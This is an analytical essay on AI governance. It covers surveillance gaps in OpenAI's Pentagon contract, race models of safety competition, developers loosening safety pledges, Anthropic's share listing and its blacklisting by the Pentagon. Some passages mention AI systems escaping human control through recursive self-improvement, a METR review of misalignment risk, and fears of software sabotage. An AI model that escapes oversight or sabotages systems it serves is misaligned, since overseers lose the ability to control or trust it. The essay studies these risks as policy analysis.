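A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the language on intentional surveillance lets the department do what it likes and call the result a mistake. That is probably too pessimistic about a program to profile a whole American city, which nobody could plausibly run by accident. But it is a fair warning about the diplomat's contacts and any search abroad that predictably returns thousands of Americans. Banning uses that the Pentagon knows will monitor Americans would close much of this gap.

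Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would count building dossiers from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance". The published excerpt doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his criticism is easy to check against the text. In everyday English, compiling a file on someone's movements from purchased records is monitoring, and the amendment's mention of purchased data suggests it was meant to cover this. Still, a definition that covered analyzing records the government already holds would be much safer than relying on everyday English.

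### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This could be the most valuable protection, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought the phone locations, is also a Pentagon intelligence agency, and an exclusion is much easier to apply than a rule about intentions.

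However, the contract language OpenAI quoted did not include the exclusion. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, argued that a real exclusion would be in the contract and that OpenAI should publish it. Carson did not believe the contract contained one, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence analysis for the war in Iran. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, has said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so the company evidently thinks it could later negotiate the exclusion away.

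Even a binding exclusion would have gaps. Military headquarters have their own intelligence staff, who don't belong to an intelligence agency. One of these staff members could receive purchased records from an excluded agency and analyze them with OpenAI's model.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI says the contract fixes today's standards for surveillance law as well as autonomous weapons, but the published wording on surveillance doesn't clearly support this. It cites the "FISA Act of 1978", the main statute on foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress has amended the act many times since passing it in 1978, and OpenAI plainly means the current version. "Applicable laws" would normally mean the laws in force when someone uses the system. A contract that froze the law would usually specify a date, and the full text may do so.

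A freeze would also preserve the current law's faults. Agencies can legally buy location records today, so a freeze would give no protection against those purchases beyond what the amendment adds. It also wouldn't stop the government from changing its interpretation of the law, which officials can do in a classified memo without any change to the statute. A freeze would mainly help against a repeal. If Congress abolished a warrant requirement next year, OpenAI could still insist on it.

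### OpenAI's replies to its critics

OpenAI says it relies on its safeguards and cleared staff as well as the contract, which OpenAI could terminate if the Pentagon violated its terms. It also says the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to conduct it.

That last assurance covers only what the Pentagon counts as mass surveillance. When someone asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercial data at scale, Mulligan answered that the department has no legal authority to do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had concluded otherwise, at least for phone location data. If OpenAI shared Mulligan's assumption when it negotiated its original terms, that would explain why those terms did not address data purchases.

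The technical safeguards could catch an explicit request to follow a named American, but they would be less likely to catch a request to merge two tables by device number, which looks like routine office work. OpenAI could terminate the contract over a violation only if it found out about it. According to CNBC, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology. This is to be expected from a military customer, but it makes the exact wording of the contract more important, and the public has seen only excerpts.

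### Whether legislation should replace company limits

A stricter contract would still leave the decision to a company and an agency. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Abiri (2026) argues that neither contracts nor company constitutions can replace public institutions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, but the constitution may not cover the company's military models. The limits in the Pentagon dispute came from a contract, and the military kept using Claude in Iran after the government had ordered agencies to stop. Abiri thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should decide questions such as whether AI should identify bombing targets.

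Abiri also warns that a long and thoughtful company document can make a question look settled when citizens have never had a say in it. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and a partner organization asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, and a model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions while performing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This is good evidence that public participation is feasible. But a panel of citizens can't order an agency to open its files, so for surveillance there is no real alternative to a legislature and courts.

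Abiri is right that a company lacks the authority to settle these questions for everyone. The argument is less convincing if it means that contracts achieve nothing. Public criticism led to a written restriction on purchased data in OpenAI's contract within days, while Congress has debated those purchases for years. Statutes on secret programs are also hard to enforce. A contract can reasonably serve as a temporary limit, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to delay legislation.

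OpenAI now takes a similar view of its own role, saying in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that companies should help inform these decisions but not make them alone. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but doesn't name a bill, so it is hard to tell how strict a law OpenAI would accept.

### Bills in Congress

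The most direct proposal on purchased data was the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended, and the bill lapsed. The House vote weakens the argument that Congress has chosen to allow these purchases.

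The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, including for mass domestic surveillance. It could cover records that the government already holds, which a ban on buying records would miss. But it would leave civilian agencies free to do the same analysis, so the bill and a purchase ban would work better together.

Senator Kelly's provision on autonomous weapons in the Senate's annual defense bill doesn't address surveillance. As of December 2026, all such proposals have little time left, because any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

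If Congress passed a statute prohibiting a practice, every contract with an "any lawful use" term would stop permitting it, including those that have not been made public. No developer would have to renegotiate, and the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers.

Someone would still have to detect violations. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would give government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind AI-assisted decisions. OpenAI says overseeing the government is not its job, a more modest position than its February claim that it could independently verify that nobody crossed its red lines.

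Such tools could help an inspector general review thousands of decisions, but only if the agency kept the records. GSA's September clause requires a summary of a model's recorded steps and an audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Congress could require the same of the Pentagon's classified systems and give inspectors a right to see the results.

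## How commercial pressure acts on safety commitments

Until legislatures act, many limits on dangerous AI depend on promises developers wrote for themselves. A developer can lose customers, revenue or time by keeping a promise, while a rival that promised nothing avoids those losses. Commercial pressure is the resulting incentive to weaken a promise or not make one.

### A race in which safety costs speed

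This can happen even to developers who care about safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster.

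Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know it. If the weaker team takes no safety precautions, its score is 0.6. The stronger team's score is 0.8 minus its safety level, so it wins only if that level is below 0.2, which means accepting a chance of disaster above 80%. It may still want to win, because disaster would be certain if the weaker team won without precautions.

Whether the weaker team would go that far depends on how much it minds losing, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − 0.2, so winning is worth roughly that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The weaker team therefore stays out as long as *s* is no more than 0.2/*e*. In general, the leader's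 safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that gives 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose total safety.

The paper's formulas also give the overall chance of disaster. These are the results when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
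|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. More surprisingly, it falls when teams don't know where they stand. If such a team cuts safety, it only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small cut may decide the race. AI developers are probably closer to the last column than the first, since public benchmarks rank their models within days of release. But the model leaves out regulators and customers, who could use test results to demand more safety, so it doesn't give developers a good reason to keep those results secret.

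The model also leaves out repeated competition. It has one race and one winner, whereas real companies sell a series of products. Safety can then add to a company's score, because a customer such as a bank may pay extra for an AI system that doesn't leak its data. The model is best read as explaining how a careful team can end up taking large risks, and its percentages are not forecasts.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the problem over time. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels both are stable, so two firms may race only because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing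 can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the previous round.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make it easier for competing developers to cooperate on safety:

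- high trust, meaning that each expects the others to cooperate
- shared upside, a large gain if everyone cooperates
- shared downside, a large loss if nobody does
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- low advantage, a small gain for a company that cheats while others cooperate

The conditions depend on one another, because trusting a rival affects a company's choice only if the payoff from cheating is low enough. Suppose two companies can each test a new model for two more months or release it now. If both test, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both release, each gets 3. A company that releases alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 2. Releasing is better whatever the rival does, even for a company that trusts its rival to test. Now suppose that fines or wary customers reduce the payoff from releasing alone to 5. Testing is then the better choice for any company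 that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test.

Askell and colleagues also recommended correcting false beliefs, such as an exaggerated view of how much developers' interests conflict. By 2026 the leading developers largely agreed about the danger but kept racing. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman and Musk said they agreed. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had voiced concern about losing control of AI. Pachocki still said OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because it was the only way to stay at the frontier.

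The developers share the risks, but they don't trust one another much and each has a lot to lose. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson asking for a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. Verification would help companies trust one another. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as collusion.

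### Google's weapons pledge

Developers have changed several important promises since 2018. Competition is one possible reason, but a company may also have found that a promise was badly drafted, seen a new threat, or responded to a new government. The timing and wording of each change help distinguish these reasons. For instance, a company that only wanted to fix an unclear rule would probably replace it with a clearer one.

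Google made its pledge after employees protested its Pentagon contract for Project Maven. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". That October it gave up the chance to win a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion by withdrawing from the bidding, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

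Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles on February 4, 2025. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. By May 2026, Google had one of the agreements for classified work that, according to the Pentagon, allow all lawful operational use.

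Google deleted the ban two weeks after President Trump took office, but it had started returning to defense work earlier, so the new government is probably not the full explanation. In 2022, under President Biden, it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year is a serious reason to help democracies defend themselves, but it better supports an exception for their defense than deleting the ban.

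Competition for national security customers seems the best explanation for why Google changed its wording, with the war and the new administration making the change easier to defend. By early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to those customers. The old wording also fit general-purpose models poorly, since hurting people is not the principal purpose of Gemini even if an army uses it to choose targets, but Google could have addressed that by listing prohibited uses instead, as Anthropic did.

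### OpenAI's military ban and its clause on rivals

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among its prohibited uses. The revised policy still prohibited using its services to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", but no longer banned military use in general. OpenAI did not announce the change, and the public learned of it from The Intercept. The company said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fit its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software.

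Learning is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's change than for Google's. OpenAI's ban on all military use also excluded harmless work, and the company replaced it with a rule about harm. A change of government can't explain the revision, because Biden was still president. Commercial interest could, since the revision opened a large market, and both explanations could be true. OpenAI's later steps are harder to attribute to better drafting. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and by 2026 it had accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes" in classified work.

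In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its frontier safety framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

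These conditions are sensible, and announcing an adjustment is much better than making one quietly. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could let all of them lower their standards in turn, with each staying slightly more careful than the developer that moved before it. Teams in the race model reach a dangerous equilibrium in much the same way, through a series of small cuts to safety.

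### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, stated that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the corresponding safety requirements. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, of which Anthropic (2026) wrote, "Rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals".

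Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces the clause through earlier versions of the policy. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, from October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. This later clause was in a footnote, and many readers believed that the pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

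Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
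- The federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so a warning from Anthropic was unlikely to bring rules for everyone.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had a motive to decide it hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger a very expensive pause.

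Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy partly reflected what it had learned. Two weeks earlier, it had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model could automate the work of a junior researcher. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to redraw a threshold but a much weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause, since a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more cause to wait. Anthropic dropped the commitment because pausing while competitors continued had become too great a commercial disadvantage. The timing supports this, because Anthropic kept the protections it already had and gave up the stricter ones that would have applied to future models.

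The policy change came three days before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, but the two are probably unrelated. The policy deals with catastrophic risks from a model's capabilities. It doesn't cover autonomous weapons or surveillance, the subjects of the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic did not concede on either.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it, but does not claim that one caused the other. Anthropic kept the commitment while its valuation rose to $183 billion, a proportionally much larger increase than the later rise to $380 billion, so rising value alone is a poor explanation. Its models also became more capable over the same period, which brought the commitment's expensive requirements closer to taking effect.

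According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic will still consider slowing down under the new policy if it is in the lead and judges that its progress would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. This is close to the rule the race model predicts, in which the leader is as safe as its lead allows. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. It had always been free to do so, and the old policy mattered because it took away some of the company's discretion over whether to pause.

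Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, invoked the escape clause while arguing that the added risk was small, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last, and value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which also cover some models it uses only internally. They make a good case for candor, but competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left out binding promises that would have been easy to keep. As they point out, it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a very capable model.

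Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, sees the rewrite as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety". She argues that the company's policies, like AI policy in general, neglect present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. On that view, the pause was never the most important commitment.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It argued that open American models would help the United States and its allies keep their lead. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted an older Llama model. Anyone can download Llama, so the ban had mainly restrained customers who respected the terms. Meta can therefore argue more plausibly than most developers that it changed its policy because of something it had learned,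 although it also wanted government business.

xAI has fewer promises to break. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a final version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the framework in August. A missed deadline is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because disorganization would look the same, but xAI evidently did not let the unfinished framework hold up the model.

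Companies have also strengthened some promises over the same years. Anthropic added its Risk Reports and in April 2026 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, request outside reviews of them. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after public criticism. But the additions mostly concern disclosure, while the deletions mostly concern what a company may build or sell. If companies were only learning from experience, they would probably have added some limits on building and selling too. Pausing can lose a company its lead over competitors, while publishing a report does little to slow it down.

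### Whether companies keep the promises they still have

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to look for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

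These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would get a zero. Companies have good reasons to withhold security details that could help attackers. But outsiders can't rely on a promise they can't check, so the low score is informative even if security is better than it suggests.

A panel of independent experts graded eight companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The index grades the quality of a company's practices, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises can still do badly. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, which is a reason to look at its evidence as well as its grades.

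Anthropic reviewed its own record in 2024 and found four shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk from all four minimal, which seems fair. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter protections for its newest models, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Both changes were modest, but a company that writes its own rules can restore compliance by relaxing them, and a score based only on kept promises would not reflect this.

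Anthropic's current policy relies on Risk Reports, one of which was reviewed by METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic kept its promise to publish the report, yet METR's criticism shows that keeping a promise to disclose can guarantee little about safety.

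Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. This may give companies a reason to promise less, because they can be held to what they publish. Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports one critic's complaint that this document is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company.

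### Promises that developers kept at a cost

In October, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin at length, listing costly decisions Anthropic had made. It had supported SB 53, blocked dangerous biology requests very aggressively, delayed the release of Mythos, refused the Pentagon's terms, backed export controls on chips and declined to sell to companies based in China. Amodei said that cutting off Chinese-linked companies cost Anthropic substantial revenue, and that the clash with the Pentagon lost it a customer and put other business at risk.

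Amodei conceded that one could find an ulterior motive for each decision. For example, chip controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. A commercial motive for refusing the Pentagon is much harder to find, which makes the refusal the best evidence that a developer can keep a commitment under pressure. Anthropic could have accepted "any lawful use", as its competitors did, and few of its civilian customers would have noticed.

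Calvin's list includes the abandoned pause, contracts for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using Claude to speed up AI research. Both lists are largely accurate, and they are more compatible than the argument suggests. Refusing a customer or a use costs money but barely slows the development of the next model. A pause does delay the next model, which is far more damaging to a company in a race. Anthropic has mostly kept its promises to refuse customers or uses, and has dropped its main promise to pause. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Google dropped its weapons pledge even though the pledge limited only uses.

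### Employee protest

The Maven protest succeeded because the contract was small and Google depended on engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. Employees have had less success since. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

In 2026 protest shifted from particular contracts to the race to develop AI. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions an open letter that called for controls on the pace of AI development. By July 28 it had more than 1,100 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki also signed. With a chief executive among the signatories, employees were joining their company in asking someone else to make restraint possible, rather than asking their employer to change its mind.

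Other employees left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September with a post that received more than 170 million views. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned. thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies in their culture as much as in rules or laws.

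Employees who leave are not a random sample, and neither departure shows that a company broke a specific commitment. But their accounts support the race explanation over the simpler one that developers don't believe their own warnings. Coxon's case also shows how owning shares can complicate protest. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he still held OpenAI equity, which he called "blood money", and that after public ridicule he promised to give its value to AI safety organizations.

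### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By the end of that day, its valuation had fallen to $1.3 trillion. Exame puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion.

Anthropic's documents for investors presented faster AI development as a strength. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* describes a "virtuous cycle" in the securities filing, in which each version of Claude helps build the next, giving the company an advantage. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Anthropic claimed that its accelerated development was "strengthening our leadership position", although it had warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. These statements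 are compatible, because a company has to tell investors about both its advantages and its risks. But investors who paid for the advantage will expect Anthropic to use it, which makes a future slowdown harder.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board even after the listing. These arrangements let directors put safety ahead of profit without obviously failing in their duty. They don't require directors to do so in any particular case, and the trust already existed when Anthropic gave up its pause commitment.

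### The statement against Anthropic

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the statement's main charges are that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", has undercut its own safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

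More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The signatories range from people who want to slow AI down, like Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, to accelerationists. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a direct competitor. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who did not sign, told Gizmodo that the text was too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told Gizmodo that some organizations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding.

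Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. When Coxon made similar charges in September, the company said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Kaplan had also denied that the February rewrite was a U-turn, arguing that if Anthropic alone paused, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

The first two charges are largely accurate. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while working toward it, and it dropped the pause. Its defense is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front than without it. Even if that is true, Anthropic could still be unsafe, just as the leader in the worked example is safer than its rival but still very likely to cause a disaster. The statement is a judgment on the company's conduct and includes no test of its models. Anthropic's defense also needs evidence that its lead makes other developers more careful. Anthropic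 can point to the 11 companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after it did, but its critics can reply that its success also pushes the others to move faster.

The evidence for the charge about lobbying is more mixed. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but did not formally endorse it. The next year, it supported SB 53. The center's explanation is that Anthropic backs rules it can already meet and resists those that would constrain its plans.

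A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with some congressional offices in 2026 lends this some support, because it would have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Congress should override the states only with a very strong federal standard. He also said the company would revise the draft to leave states a larger role. The draft was not purely self-serving, because it would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, a power that could one day apply to Claude.

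Commercial success can also weaken outside scrutiny. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and the center argues that safety organizations hesitate to criticize a company whose leaders may fund them. The center exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the field's only funder, since other foundations pay for much of the work. Still, the pledge is now worth many billions of dollars, and money from it would make a noticeable difference to a small research group.

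The listing gave outsiders one new way to apply pressure. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the mission. $2 million is a tiny stake in a company of Anthropic's size, so a few investors could bring a case. But courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so such a suit would probably fail unless the board had ignored the mission altogether.

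## How government pressure acts on developers: the exclusion of Anthropic

Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. A government can do that too, but it can also forbid other companies to use a developer's products, or order the developer to sell. The US government has four main ways to put pressure on a supplier:

- It can choose another vendor, which costs the supplier only the sales it hoped to make.
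- It can end a contract. Federal contracts usually allow this even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.
- It can bar its contractors from using the supplier's products, so that the supplier also loses customers who wanted to keep buying.
- It can compel supply. The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them first.

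In February 2026, Hegseth threatened both to blacklist Anthropic and to force it to sell to the government. Only a state has these powers over a supplier, though any large customer can switch vendors or end a contract.

### Two threats that pulled in opposite directions

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The government did not dispute an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later relied on it. According to this account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make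 Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

Using the Defense Production Act would imply that Claude was too important to lose, which contradicts the designation's premise that it was too dangerous to keep in military systems. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, saw this contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear Anthropic.

The Pentagon could reasonably value Claude and also want to end its dependence on Anthropic, which sets conditions on how the model is used. But this explanation fails if the Pentagon is worried about sabotage, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to deliver software for a war.

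It is also unclear whether compulsion would have worked. The regulations under the Defense Production Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms. No court has ruled on that argument, because Hegseth blacklisted the company instead of invoking the Act.

### From the ultimatum to the courts

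The two sides had been exchanging draft contract language by email since December. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

On February 26 Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

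Taken literally, this last order was a much greater danger to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both work for the military.

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the protections in that deal "safety theater" and attributed the government's hostility partly to Anthropic's failure to support Trump. Meanwhile, civilian agencies had begun to drop Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

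On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. One is a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military information systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers purchasing across the government. In an email to Amodei the next morning about the latest draft contract, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1.

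Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic's case against the Section 3252 designation and the two February 27 announcements went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

Lin temporarily blocked those measures on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies again, but not to the Pentagon, and defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

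The military kept using Claude during the Iran war while it prepared replacements, and had stopped by early October, including in the Maven targeting system. Its reliance on Claude for seven months casts doubt on the concern that Anthropic might sabotage military software. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that removing working software during a war would have been more dangerous.

### Official interest in Mythos

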